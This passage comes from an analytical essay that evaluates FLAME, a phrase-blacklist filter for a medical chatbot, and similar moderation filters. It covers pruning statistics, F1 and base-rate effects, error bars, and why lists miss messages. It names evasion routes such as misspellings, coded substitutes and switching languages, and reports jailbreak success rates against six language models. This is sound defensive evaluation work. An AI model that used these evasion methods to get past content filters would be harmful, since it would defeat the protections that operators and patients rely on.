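| 1. I drink alcohol at weekends | alcohol | none |
| 2. Does alcohol affect this drug? | alcohol, drug | none |
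| 3. Which drug helps with hay fever? | drug | none |
| 4. My knife slipped while I was following a recipe | knife, recipe | knife, recipe |
| 5. I've had a headache since the election | election | election |

Before pruning, the list would flag five of the ten messages. Pruning deletes five of the seven phrases and leaves "bomb" and "python", neither of which flags any of the ten. The fourth and fifth messages each contain a phrase that no other message has, so the estimated false-positive rate on new messages is 2 in 10, or 20%.

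Leaving out one message at a time shows why. Without message 4, "knife" and "recipe" would have stayed on the list, and the filter would have flagged message 4 when it arrived. Leaving out message 1 would change nothing, because message 2 would still have removed "alcohol". Ten messages are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for 20,000.

The estimate for false alarms must count messages rather than phrases, because a message with two phrases of its own, like message 4, can cause only one false alarm. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where each observation can have many features, as a message can have many phrases. Its estimate of how many new features the next observation will have is the number of features found in exactly one observation, divided by the number of observations.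 In the example, that is 3 in 10. This figure can never be lower than the estimate for false alarms, because every message counted in that estimate has at least one phrase of its own.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The estimate depends on the messages being independent, but FLAME's pruning messages are not quite independent. The program gets them by splitting up whole dialogues, and people tend to repeat themselves within a conversation. If messages 1 and 2 came from the same patient, "alcohol" would no longer count as safely removed, since nobody else mentioned it. A new patient's messages come from a new conversation, so the developers should leave out one dialogue at a time and count its messages that contain a candidate phrase found in no other dialogue. In the example, this would add messages 1 and 2 to the count and double the estimate to 40%.

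The estimated false-positive rate is also reliable only if new messages come from the same source as the old ones. Pruning a list on last year's conversations can't remove banned phrases that patients only started using this year, for example because of a new drug or an epidemic. The same problem arises when a chatbot begins to serve children or a different region. In such cases the true rate will usually be higher than the estimate.

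At FLAME's measured false-positive rate of 1.38%, about 276 of the 20,000 pruning messages would have a candidate phrase of their own. Bakulin and colleagues don't report this count, but could get it from their existing data. A much lower count would suggest that the test messages differ from the pruning messages, or that repetition within dialogues hides some of the risk.

### Why more pruning data helps less and less

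Adding harmless messages to the pruning set can only remove phrases from the blacklist, so it can never increase the false-positive rate. But each added message helps less as the set grows, because common phrases are removed first.

Suppose a candidate phrase occurs in a share p of harmless messages. It survives pruning on n messages with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that it survives and then appears in the next message is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Ayed and colleagues sum this probability over all features to get the expected number of new features in the next observation. One more pruning message reduces a phrase's contribution to that sum by p²(1 − p)ⁿ, a reduction that shrinks as n grows.

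| Share of harmless messages with the phrase | Survives 20,000 messages | Survives 40,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically never | practically never |
| 1 in 20,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 96% |

Doubling the set from 20,000 to 40,000 messages removes many more of the phrases that occur in about 1 in 20,000 messages. The first 20,000 messages already remove phrases that occur in 1 in 1,000, and the larger set still leaves in most of those that occur in 1 in a million. One phrase that rare does little harm, but 10,000 of them could together raise the false-positive rate by about one percentage point, and the extra 20,000 messages would remove only about 200 of them.

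How quickly the benefit shrinks depends on how many rare phrases there are. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) show that the shape of the probability distribution determines how fast the unseen share falls, and they describe natural language as heavy-tailed, meaning that rare items make up much of the total. However much text a developer collects, new text will contain word combinations that the old text didn't. A list with many two- and three-word entries should therefore keep producing a few false alarms even after thorough pruning. Dropping rare candidates in the fourth step helps, since a phrase the language model wrote only once is more likely to be an accident.

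### What pruning costs in recall

Pruning also deletes entries that would have caught prohibited messages. In the small example, pruning removed "election" from the list because of the message from the patient with a headache. The filter would then let through "Who will win the election?" unless a longer phrase from the question was on the list.

FLAME's rule doesn't account for how useful an entry is. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1 in 50 prohibited messages and 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. Pruning on 20,000 messages has about an 86% chance of deleting it. The deletion lowers the false-positive rate by at most 0.01 percentage points but can lower recall by as much as 2 points. Even if only one message in a hundred is prohibited, the phrase would catch about two prohibited messages for every harmless one it blocked. A rule based on shares, like LIST's, could keep it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses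 such a rule for a list of biology terms, keeping a term if at least 40% of its occurrences are in the papers the researchers want to remove.

More pruning data makes this worse. As the set grows, the program eventually deletes every phrase that ever appears in a harmless message, so the list loses useful entries along with accidental ones. If even one political message is mislabelled as one of the 20,000 harmless ones, the program also deletes every candidate phrase in it, and these are likely to be among the best entries for politics.

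Deleting every phrase that ever flags a harmless message is still reasonable for a list of 100,000 entries, because nobody could weigh each phrase by hand and small risks add up across so many. A chatbot's answer about an election may also run to several hundred words, and losing one entry matters little if a dozen others match. Pruning mainly makes the filter miss short messages, which may contain only one telling phrase. Bakulin and colleagues report recall only for the finished list, so it is unclear how much recall FLAME lost through pruning.

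## What does the reported F1 score of 0.95 show?

Bakulin and colleagues tested the finished list on 9,178 labelled messages, 54% of them prohibited. The list flagged 90.9% of the prohibited messages and 1.38% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 98.7% and an F1 score of 94.7%. Shaposhnikov and colleagues report that CLARITY's moderator had an F1 score of 0.95 and a false-positive rate below 1.5% on 10,000 messages.

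These are good results for word matching. FLAME's results show that a list can separate prohibited messages from harmless ones when a test set contains about as many of each. They don't show how often a flagged message would actually be prohibited in a live chat, where prohibited messages are probably much rarer. With the same recall and false-positive rate, FLAME's F1 score would be 0.56 if one message in 100 were prohibited and 0.12 if one in 1,000 were.

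### The counts behind the score

Bakulin and colleagues report only rates, but these give approximate counts. Of the 9,178 messages, 54%, or about 4,956, were prohibited, and 90.9% of those is 4,505. The other 4,222 were harmless, and 1.38% of those is 58.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 4,505 | 451 | 4,956 |
| Harmless | 58 | 4,164 | 4,222 |
| Total | 4,563 | 4,615 | 9,178 |

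The F1 score uses three of the four inner cells, which are the hits (prohibited messages flagged), the misses and the false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) = 9,010 / (9,010 + 451 + 58) = 0.947

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes how to check whether a set of published scores could all come from one such table. FLAME's scores could, because its precision, recall and false-positive rate imply that between 52% and 55% of the messages were prohibited, which fits the 54% reported in the FLAME paper. The check makes an arithmetic error unlikely, but it can't reveal a problem with the messages themselves.

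Shaposhnikov and colleagues give neither the recall nor the share of prohibited messages, so readers cannot rebuild CLARITY's table. If the false-positive rate was 1.4% and half of the 10,000 messages were prohibited, an F1 score of 0.95 means a recall of about 92%. If only a fifth were prohibited, the same false-positive rate and F1 score mean a recall of about 96%. The filter would then miss roughly half the share of prohibited messages that it would miss in the first case.

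### The case for F1

The harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a blacklist with a single, very specific entry might catch 1% of prohibited messages and never flag a harmless one. Its precision would be 100% and its recall 1%. The ordinary average of these is 50.5%, which makes a nearly useless list look mediocre, but the harmonic mean is about 2%. According to *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), the main reason to use F1 is that a developer can't get a high score by improving one rate and neglecting the other.

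Neither precision nor recall can therefore be lower than F1 / (2 − F1), since the other can't exceed 100%. For a score of 0.95 this minimum is 0.905. If CLARITY's score is for the prohibited class, its moderator must have caught at least about 90% of the prohibited messages in its test set, whatever share of the set they made up. F1 / (2 − F1) also equals the number of prohibited messages that were flagged, divided by the number of messages that were prohibited, flagged or both. For FLAME that is 4,505 of 5,014, or 90%.

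F1 is also convenient for comparing two versions of a list on the same messages. The share of prohibited messages is then the same for both versions, which avoids most of the problems described below. Those problems arise when someone compares scores from different test sets or expects the same score in live use.

### When one error costs more than the other

F1 gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. The F-beta score lets the developer change that:

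Fβ = (1 + β²) × hits / ((1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false alarms)

In an Fβ score, each miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm. Most of FLAME's errors are misses, so its score falls to 0.92 with β = 2, where a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, and rises to 0.97 with β = 0.5, where the weights are reversed.

Either weighting could be right for a medical assistant, depending on the subject. Missing a request for help with an attack is far worse than wrongly blocking a patient, but missing a request for a soup recipe does almost no harm, so wrongly blocking a patient is the worse error in that case. FLAME's list covers both kinds of subject, and a single score applies the same weighting to all of them. A hospital could apply its own weights if it had separate scores for each subject, but neither paper reports such scores.

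### A filter that flags everything

A filter that flagged all 9,178 test messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 54%. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.54 / 1.54, or 0.70, even though patients couldn't use the service because every message would be blocked. A sensible baseline for this test set is therefore 0.70 rather than zero. FLAME's score of 0.947 is a little over four fifths of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, which is still good but less impressive than 0.947 looks on a scale that starts at zero.

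The F1 score from flagging every message depends on the base rate. If 1% of messages were prohibited, that score would be 0.02. A score of 0.70 would then be an achievement, because a list with FLAME's recall would need about half of FLAME's false-positive rate to reach it.

A filter that flags everything can still get a high F1 score because the formula leaves out correct passes, the harmless messages that the filter lets through. Deleting all 4,164 correct passes from FLAME's test set would leave the F1 score at 0.947, even though the filter would then have flagged every remaining harmless message. In an example by Baygin and colleagues with 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, F1 stays at 0.900 as the number of correct passes rises from 0 to 10,000.

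This makes sense for search engines, where the measure has long been popular. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that nobody searching a large collection cares about the many irrelevant documents the engine didn't return. But in a medical chat, a correct pass means that a patient got an answer, which is the purpose of the service.

### The same filter at other base rates

Recall and the false-positive rate each describe one class of message, so changing the proportions of the two classes doesn't affect them. Precision mixes the classes. If π is the base rate, R the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

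precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, uses this formula to recalculate precision at the base rate expected in deployment. The table below recalculates FLAME's precision in the same way, with R = 0.909 and f = 0.0138. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, an alternative to F1 discussed later.

| Prohibited messages | Hits per 100,000 messages | False alarms per 100,000 messages | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation |
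|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 49,086 | 635 | 98.7% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 4,545 | 1,311 | 78% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 909 | 1,366 | 40% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,379 | 6% | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The filter makes the same decision about any given message in every row. As prohibited messages become rarer, it catches fewer of them, while the number of false alarms barely changes. Below a base rate of about 1.5%, most of FLAME's flags would be wrong. For half its flags to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, FLAME would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, one-fifteenth of the measured rate.

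This also applies to detectors that don't use word lists. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a fraud detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, almost the same as FLAME's. At a base rate of 1%, its precision is 47.6%. Because operators rarely know their base rate, the paper recommends publishing precision for a range of plausible base rates.

The best public evidence on which row is realistic comes from general chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote disallowed content in real ChatGPT conversations in March 2026, as judged by AI graders. Per 100,000 replies, about 110 contained disallowed sexual content, 63 harassment, 39 hate and 4 unsafe help with self-harm. All eleven categories of disallowed content add up to about 312, or 0.3%,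 and the true total is lower if some replies fall into more than one category.

A medical assistant that also bans cooking and programming should have a higher base rate than that, since harmless off-topic requests are surely more common than hate. Shaposhnikov and colleagues mention that 3.4% of CLARITY's dialogues were "non-target", which they don't define but probably means off topic. The share of prohibited messages would be lower than 3.4% if patients in those dialogues also wrote ordinary messages. At a base rate of 1% to 3%, which seems a fair guess, FLAME's precision would be between 40% and 67%.

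The base rate also changes between model versions. Williams and colleagues found that hateful replies rose from about 18 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to about 39 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. Upgrading the language model could therefore change a filter's F1 score even if nobody edited the blacklist.

A developer can estimate the base rate from the share of live messages that the filter flags. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the relationship: the share flagged is πR + (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives

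π = (share flagged − f) / (R − f).

If FLAME flagged 2.3% of live messages, the base rate would be (0.023 − 0.0138) / (0.909 − 0.0138), or about 1%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate, and would rise to about 1.4% if that rate were 1% in live use instead of 1.38%.

These calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test. Real patients may write different messages from those in the test set, so the recalculated scores illustrate the effect of the base rate and are not forecasts for any particular hospital.

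### Comparing scores within CLARITY

CLARITY's emergency detector has an F1 score of 0.59, compared with FLAME's 0.95. Most of the gap comes from recall, which is 49% for the detector and 91% for FLAME, rather than from the difference in base rates. The detector's precision, recall and false-positive rate imply that roughly one in ten of its test chats was an emergency. FLAME's F1 score would have been 0.89 if one in ten of its test messages had been prohibited. If 54% of the detector's chats had been emergencies, its score would have risen only to about 0.65.

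Comparing different kinds of F1 score can be more misleading. Shaposhnikov and colleagues report 0.94 for CLARITY's question detector, which recognises clarifying questions from patients. This is a macro-average, the mean of one F1 score with questions as the target class and another with all other messages as the target. They don't specify which kind they used for the moderator. The choice hardly matters on a balanced test set, where FLAME scores 0.947 for prohibited messages and 0.942 for harmless ones. If 1% of messages were prohibited, it would score 0.56 for prohibited messages, 0.99 for harmless ones and 0.77 for the macro-average.

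### Alternatives to F1

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the filter's decisions and the correct labels, both written as 0 or 1. It uses all four inner cells of the table. A perfect filter scores 1, and random flagging scores about 0. In Baygin and colleagues' example with 90 hits, F1 stayed at 0.900 while the MCC rose from −0.100 with no correct passes to 0.899 with 10,000. Swapping the two classes doesn't change the MCC. For FLAME's test set, the MCC is 0.89.

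However, the MCC does not solve the base-rate problem, since it falls to 0.24 at a base rate of 0.1% (see the earlier table). *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that the MCC can become unstable when the target class is extremely rare and is harder to interpret than F1.

Precision–recall curves are also popular for rare classes. They plot precision against recall at every threshold a classifier could use, and the area under the curve summarises performance across those thresholds. A plain blacklist would be a single point on this plot. A scored word list such as LIST would have a curve, but the curve's height would still depend on the base rate.

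Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, prefer balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless messages let through, because they want a measure for choosing "judges", models that label other models' answers to compare how often those models break the rules. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1. FLAME's balanced accuracy is 0.948, and the base rate doesn't affect it.

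One of their examples shows why a measure that suits this purpose may not suit a filter. Two judges labelled 1,000 answers, 83 of which were violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has a slightly higher F1 score, 0.47 to 0.45, but A has higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. But A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms. A still has higher balanced accuracy because, with 917 harmless answers and 83 violations, one catch raises the measure as much as 11 false alarms lower it. A service that blocks patients' messages might well not accept even four extra false alarms for each extra catch.

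Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that such costs belong in the calculation. They assess 32 measures by two criteria. A model whose probabilities are correct should get the best expected value, and the measure should either be purely statistical or account properly for the costs of errors. F1 is the only measure that fails both. The first criterion matters little for a blacklist, which outputs no probabilities, but the second still applies.

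They prefer to measure usefulness by net benefit, which is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a hit. In their example of surgery for ovarian tumours, doctors accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, so each unnecessary operation has a weight of one ninth.

At a base rate of 1%, FLAME would produce about 91 hits and 137 false alarms in 10,000 messages. If wrongly blocking a patient does one ninth as much harm as stopping a prohibited message does good, the net benefit is 91 − 15 = 76 hits, and the filter is well worth having. If the harm and the good are equal, the net benefit is 91 − 137 = −46, and the service would be better off without a filter. F1 is 0.56 in both cases. An operator can't use it to decide whether to have a filter, because a service without one has no hits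 and scores zero however harmless its traffic is.

FLAME's paper gives most of the information needed for these calculations. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that averages don't show how safety detectors behave at the very low false-positive rates that services need, and that researchers should report results at the actual operating point. Bakulin and colleagues do this by giving both recall and the false-positive rate. Shaposhnikov and colleagues give only an upper limit for the false-positive rate.

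### The printed margins of error are too small

Bakulin and colleagues report a standard error after each score, which estimates how much the score would typically vary if someone repeated the test with new messages from the same source. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) explain in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* that such figures are necessary because an F1 score from a sample is only an estimate. But FLAME's standard errors are about a tenth of what they should be.

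For a share s measured on n independent messages, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n). Recall is a share of the 4,956 prohibited messages, so its standard error is

√(0.909 × 0.091 / 4,956) = 0.0041,

or 0.41 percentage points. The paper has 0.04. F1 is not a simple share, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) provides a formula based on how the score responds to small changes in each cell of the table.

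| Score | Value | Printed standard error (points) | Calculated standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Recall | 90.9% | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 94.7% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| False-positive rate | 1.38% | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The printed error for recall, 0.04 percentage points, is implausibly small. It equals about two of the 4,956 prohibited messages. If it were correct, a new sample of that size would typically produce between 449 and 453 misses, but chance alone would move the count by about 20.

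Bakulin and colleagues write that they calculated the errors by bootstrapping. This means drawing a new sample of the same size from the test messages, with repeats allowed, recalculating the score, and doing so many times. The standard deviation of the resulting scores is the standard error. The printed errors may be small because someone then divided by the square root of the number of resamples. That would give the uncertainty of the average over the resamples, which shrinks as more resamples are drawn, even if the number of test messages stays the same. With 100 resamples, this would mean dividing by ten, and all four calculated errors would then round to the printed ones. This is only a guess, since the paper doesn't give the number of resamples.

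Even with the larger error, a 95% confidence interval for FLAME's F1 score runs from about 0.942 to 0.951, which is narrow compared with the effect of the base rate. But with an error that large, the difference between FLAME's 0.947 and CLARITY's 0.95 is no evidence that either filter is better. A developer who trusted the printed errors might also mistake a gain of 0.1 percentage points on a new test set for a real improvement.

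Even the calculated errors may be too small, because the formula treats messages as independent even when they come from the same conversation or the same prompt to a language model. When Miller accounted for this kind of grouping in a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled. The usual remedy is to resample whole conversations instead of single messages.

For small groups, the bootstrap can wrongly give recall a standard error of zero. If a test set has 20 messages about extremism and the list catches all of them, every resample also has a recall of 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding a few imaginary messages to each cell of the table before resampling. Scoring FLAME separately for each subject would probably require a correction like this.

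### Unknown test messages

A standard error accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for the choice of which messages to sample from. Neither paper explains how its test messages were collected or who decided which ones were prohibited. Shaposhnikov and colleagues write in general terms that doctors and medical experts annotated CLARITY's datasets, but whether a message is about politics is not a medical question. They also don't describe the instructions for the moderator's labels.

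The 90.9% recall could depend heavily on where the prohibited test messages came from. If GigaChat Max wrote both these messages and the ones used to build the list, they would share much of their wording with the list, and recall would be higher than for messages from real people. The result is more impressive if the developers took the test messages from real conversations.

FLAME raised about 58 false alarms in the test. A pruned list can't raise false alarms on the messages used to prune it, so at least some of the harmless test messages must have been new. They could still come from the same hospitals and months as the pruning messages, or even from the same conversations.

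The average may also hide large differences between subjects. If 4,000 of the 4,956 prohibited messages were about cooking, programming and other off-topic subjects, and the list caught 99% of them, it would have caught only 57% of the remaining 956, which might be the dangerous ones. It could equally have caught more of the dangerous messages and fewer of the off-topic ones. The papers also don't separate patients' messages from the chatbot's replies. Replies tend to be longer, which gives the list more chances to match a banned phrase, rightly or wrongly.

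Labelling mistakes can make a filter look worse than it is. If annotators had marked 42 prohibited messages as harmless, about 1% of the harmless total, the list would probably have flagged about 38 of them. These correct flags would make up most of the 58 counted as false alarms, and the actual false-positive rate would be about 0.5%. Someone could check for such mistakes by reading all 58 messages.

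### From messages to conversations

Patients experience a conversation, not a message, and Bakulin and colleagues point out that one wrongly blocked message can spoil all of it. They estimate the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation with t checks as

P = 1 − (1 − FPR)ᵗ.

Each check passes a harmless message with probability 1 − FPR, and the formula multiplies these probabilities together. The first version of FLAME had a false-positive rate of about 1%, so five checks would give a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. If the service also checks the patient's five messages, there are ten checks and the chance is 9.6%. At the 1.38% rate measured on the test set, the chance is 6.7% for five checks and 13% for ten.

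When Bakulin and colleagues put FLAME into production, the reported share of conversations with a false alarm was only about 1.8 times the false-positive rate per message, rather than five or ten times. They attribute this to real use being "heavily biased towards safe use of the dialogue system". Presumably they mean that most patients write about plainly medical matters, and that the list was less likely to flag these messages wrongly than the harmless ones in the test set. If so, the false-positive rate would be lower in live use than in the test. With five independent checks per conversation, a rate of 0.36% per message would produce false alarms in about 1.8% of conversations.

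The formula also assumes that false alarms are independent, which they are not. A patient whose illness or medicine involves a banned phrase will probably use it again, and the chatbot will repeat it in its replies. A patient who describes a headache in ordinary words may never trigger the filter.

Such clustering concentrates the same number of false alarms in fewer conversations. At a rate of 1% per message and five checks per conversation, 100 conversations contain five false alarms on average. These affect 5% of conversations if no conversation has more than one, but only 1% if they always come five at a time. The observed 1.8% is within this range and would mean an average of nearly three false alarms per affected conversation. This could happen if, for example, 2% of patients had an even chance of a false alarm on every message and the other 98% had none. The average rate per message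 would still be 1%, and about 1.9% of conversations would be affected.

Both explanations fit the single figure that Bakulin and colleagues report, and both may be true, but they have different consequences for patients. If real messages are easier, a few people each get one false alarm and can carry on. A small group can hardly use the service if false alarms cluster, and rewording the question may not help them. The developers could find out which explanation is closer to the truth by using their logs to count the false alarms in each affected conversation.

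The 1.8% figure also calls for caution because Bakulin and colleagues don't explain who reported the affected conversations. If the patients did, the true share could be much higher, because many people would give up or rephrase without complaining, and some would believe the chatbot when it told them it hadn't understood.

In CLARITY's second pilot, 3.4% of the 55,856 dialogues, or about 1,900, were non-target. A rough calculation assumes that these are the dialogues the moderator should stop and that it performs like FLAME. If it catches 91% of them, it stops about 1,730. If it raises a false alarm in 2.5% of harmless dialogues (1.8 times 1.38%), it also interrupts about 1,340 of the other 54,000. Around 56% of the interrupted dialogues would then be ones it should stop, compared with the 98.7% precision on FLAME's test messages.

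## Which prohibited messages does a list miss?

FLAME's 90.9% recall means that it missed about 450 of the prohibited messages in its test set. Bakulin and colleagues don't describe those messages, but a list can miss a message for only a few reasons. Suppose a medical assistant bans everything except medicine, and the cooking section of its list has the entries "cook", "bake" and "recipe". All of these messages would get through:

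| Cause of the miss | Message |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words | What goes well with salmon tonight? |
| Slang | I need to rustle up some nosh for four |
| Another language | ¿Cómo se hace una tortilla? |
| Misspelling | Do you have a good soup recepie? |
| A subject nobody listed | Why won't my car start? |

Adding "nosh" to the list would catch the slang. The question about salmon is harder to handle, because an entry for "salmon" would also block a patient from asking whether she can eat it during pregnancy.

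### Ordinary words

The best measurements of this problem come from research on hate speech. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested HurtLex, a public list of offensive words, in eleven languages. They used about 140 hateful statements per language, none of which contained slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The list missed 54% of them in Mandarin, 61% in English, 85% in Polish and 100% in Arabic.

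The list usually caught a statement only because it named a group of people, with words such as "gay" or "black" that are just as common in harmless messages. The researchers had removed very common words from HurtLex before the test. When they put these back, the share of English statements that the list missed fell to 46%, but the share of harmless comparison messages that it flagged rose from 53% to 70%.

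Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems, so they have some commercial interest in showing that word lists fail. But an audit of the streaming site Twitch found similar failures. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, Twitch's chat filter. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments overall, but only 6% to 7% of those in the two datasets of implicit hate. About 90% of the comments it missed contained no profanity.

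The researchers then replaced the neutral names of groups in 110 of the missed comments with slurs, and AutoMod blocked all of them. The comments were already hateful before the change, so the filter was evidently reacting to the vocabulary. Twitch describes AutoMod as machine learning, which suggests that a learned classifier can behave much like a list. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found a similar weakness in commercial moderation services, which rely heavily on words for groups and struggle with hate that doesn't contain them.

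These miss rates are for messages that researchers chose because they lack telltale words, so they don't measure the share of all hateful messages that a list would miss. The rates are also probably too high for a subject like programming, because it is hard to explain how to sort a list in Python without programming terms, while people can insult each other in ordinary words. Politics is probably somewhere in between.

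### Slang and codes

People often use a word that isn't on the list without meaning to hide anything. *Social Media Mining of Long-COVID Self-Medication Reported by Reddit Users* describes a program that extracted the names of medicines from posts. The program missed "benzos", short for benzodiazepines, because the word wasn't in its index.

Some people deliberately replace sensitive words with coded substitutes. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on two Chinese video platforms. At least 11% had such substitutes in their titles, captions or other text. A list might still catch some of these videos, because the same text might also contain a listed word.

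In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) measured how well programs recognise coded language they haven't seen before. Annotators read 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and found coded language in 45% of them. The researchers trained two simple classifiers, one on words and one on short strings of letters, then tested them on posts gathered with different keywords from the training posts. Both were right about 68% of the time. Always answering "no code" would have been right 55% of the time. The language model GPT-5.4, given a description of how people form codes, was right 84% of the time. A plain list would do worse than the simple classifiers on a new code, because it can only match what is already on it. Coded language isn't always prohibited, so these figures don't directly measure missed violations.

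A list can do much better if its developers know how its users talk. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) adapted older lists of suicide-related terms to teenagers' slang. The new list caught 86% of the 749 suicide-related entries among 171,468 pieces of text that 22 adolescents had typed on their phones, and it had a better F1 score than the lists it came from. Some of the entries it missed made sense only to someone who knew what the teenager had written before. Bloom and colleagues expect such a list to need regular updates. In *Illicit drug marketing on social media in Thailand*, the researchers were still adding slang, spellings and emoji to their search terms during preliminary screening.

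*ChineseHarm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how useful this local knowledge is. It contains 1,000 messages each of gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud and illicit advertising from the violation records of a large Chinese social platform, plus 1,000 harmless texts from a public dataset. In one abusive message, the writer replaced "mother" with a word for "piano" that sounds similar in Chinese.

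The benchmark tests language models rather than lists. Each model sorts the 6,000 messages into the six categories, once unaided and once with written rules from the annotators in its instructions. The score is the average of the F1 scores for the six categories.

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.74 |
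| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| o3-mini | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The rules raised GPT-4o's score for illicit advertising from 0.53 to 0.75, but did not improve its score for abuse, which was already 0.83. If models that can read a whole sentence in context need to learn the local codes for illicit advertising, a list without those codes would presumably miss a lot of it.

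The benefit of the rules is probably overstated, though. Whenever the annotators found a prohibited message that no rule covered, they changed a rule or wrote a new one. Liu and colleagues then drew the test messages from the same collection, so every prohibited message in the test fits at least one rule, which won't be true of messages people write later.

### Languages, word forms and spelling

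FLAME's list is in Russian, so a reply in English would normally pass whatever its topic. A different alphabet has the same effect. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the Hindi messages were in Latin letters but the Hindi word list was in Hindi script, so the list missed every hateful statement. It also raised no false alarms, and checking only for those would not have revealed the failure.

A list can miss a prohibited word if it doesn't include the form used in the message. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes lists of toxic words for 200 languages. The median list has 143 entries, but the Czech list has 2,534 and the Polish list 2,004, because words in these languages have so many forms. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) notes that such lists often include some forms of a word but omit others, such as a plural. FLAME avoids most of these gaps by using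 the normal forms of words.

Even medical professionals often misspell drug names. *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs* found 1,442 misspelt forms of 409 drug names in Portuguese medical records, including 52 for the blood-pressure drug propranolol. Patients typing on their phones are unlikely to spell these names more carefully.

Deliberate misspelling can defeat a filter almost completely. Shukla and colleagues made small changes to 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod had always caught. For some kinds of change, AutoMod's recall fell from 100% to 4%, though it still caught most altered versions of the best-known slurs.

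### Subjects nobody listed

A developer can list cooking, programming and esotericism as prohibited topics, as Bakulin and colleagues did, but no one can list every topic except medicine. The list will miss the question about the car unless someone has thought to include car repair.

None of these studies measures how often this happens, and FLAME's recall may not reflect it. If the annotators marked messages as prohibited only when they concerned a listed subject, the question about the car would count as a correct pass, and the 90.9% would be the recall only for subjects the developers had thought of.

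### One list, six language models

A list built from one language model's text may also miss more when a different model writes the replies. Bakulin and colleagues built FLAME's list from text by GigaChat Max and tested it on six models. They repeatedly tried to get prohibited answers from each model, using requests in the list's language. The table gives the highest success rate they reached with and without FLAME.

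| Language model | Without FLAME | With FLAME | Share of successes that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Max | 27.7% | 3.8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100% | 11.3% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 47.2% | 51% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 44.7% | 11.3% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 8.2% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.5% | 29.6% | 30% |

These models are old, so we can infer little from the table about how current ones would behave. It is more useful for judging whether a list built from one model works on another. Bakulin and colleagues conclude that FLAME works best on the model it was built from.

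Their explanation is plausible, because language models differ in their choice of words. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the chatbots differed largely in how often they used particular words. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found distinct vocabularies when models followed the same instruction. But the words that identify a model may not be the ones on a topic blacklist, since any chatbot that explains how to bake bread, for example, will probably mention dough and yeast.

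The six results are weaker support than they look, because GigaChat had the lowest success rate without FLAME as well as with it. FLAME cut the success rate by a slightly larger factor for GPT-4o-mini (9.4) and DeepSeek (8.9) than for GigaChat (7.3).

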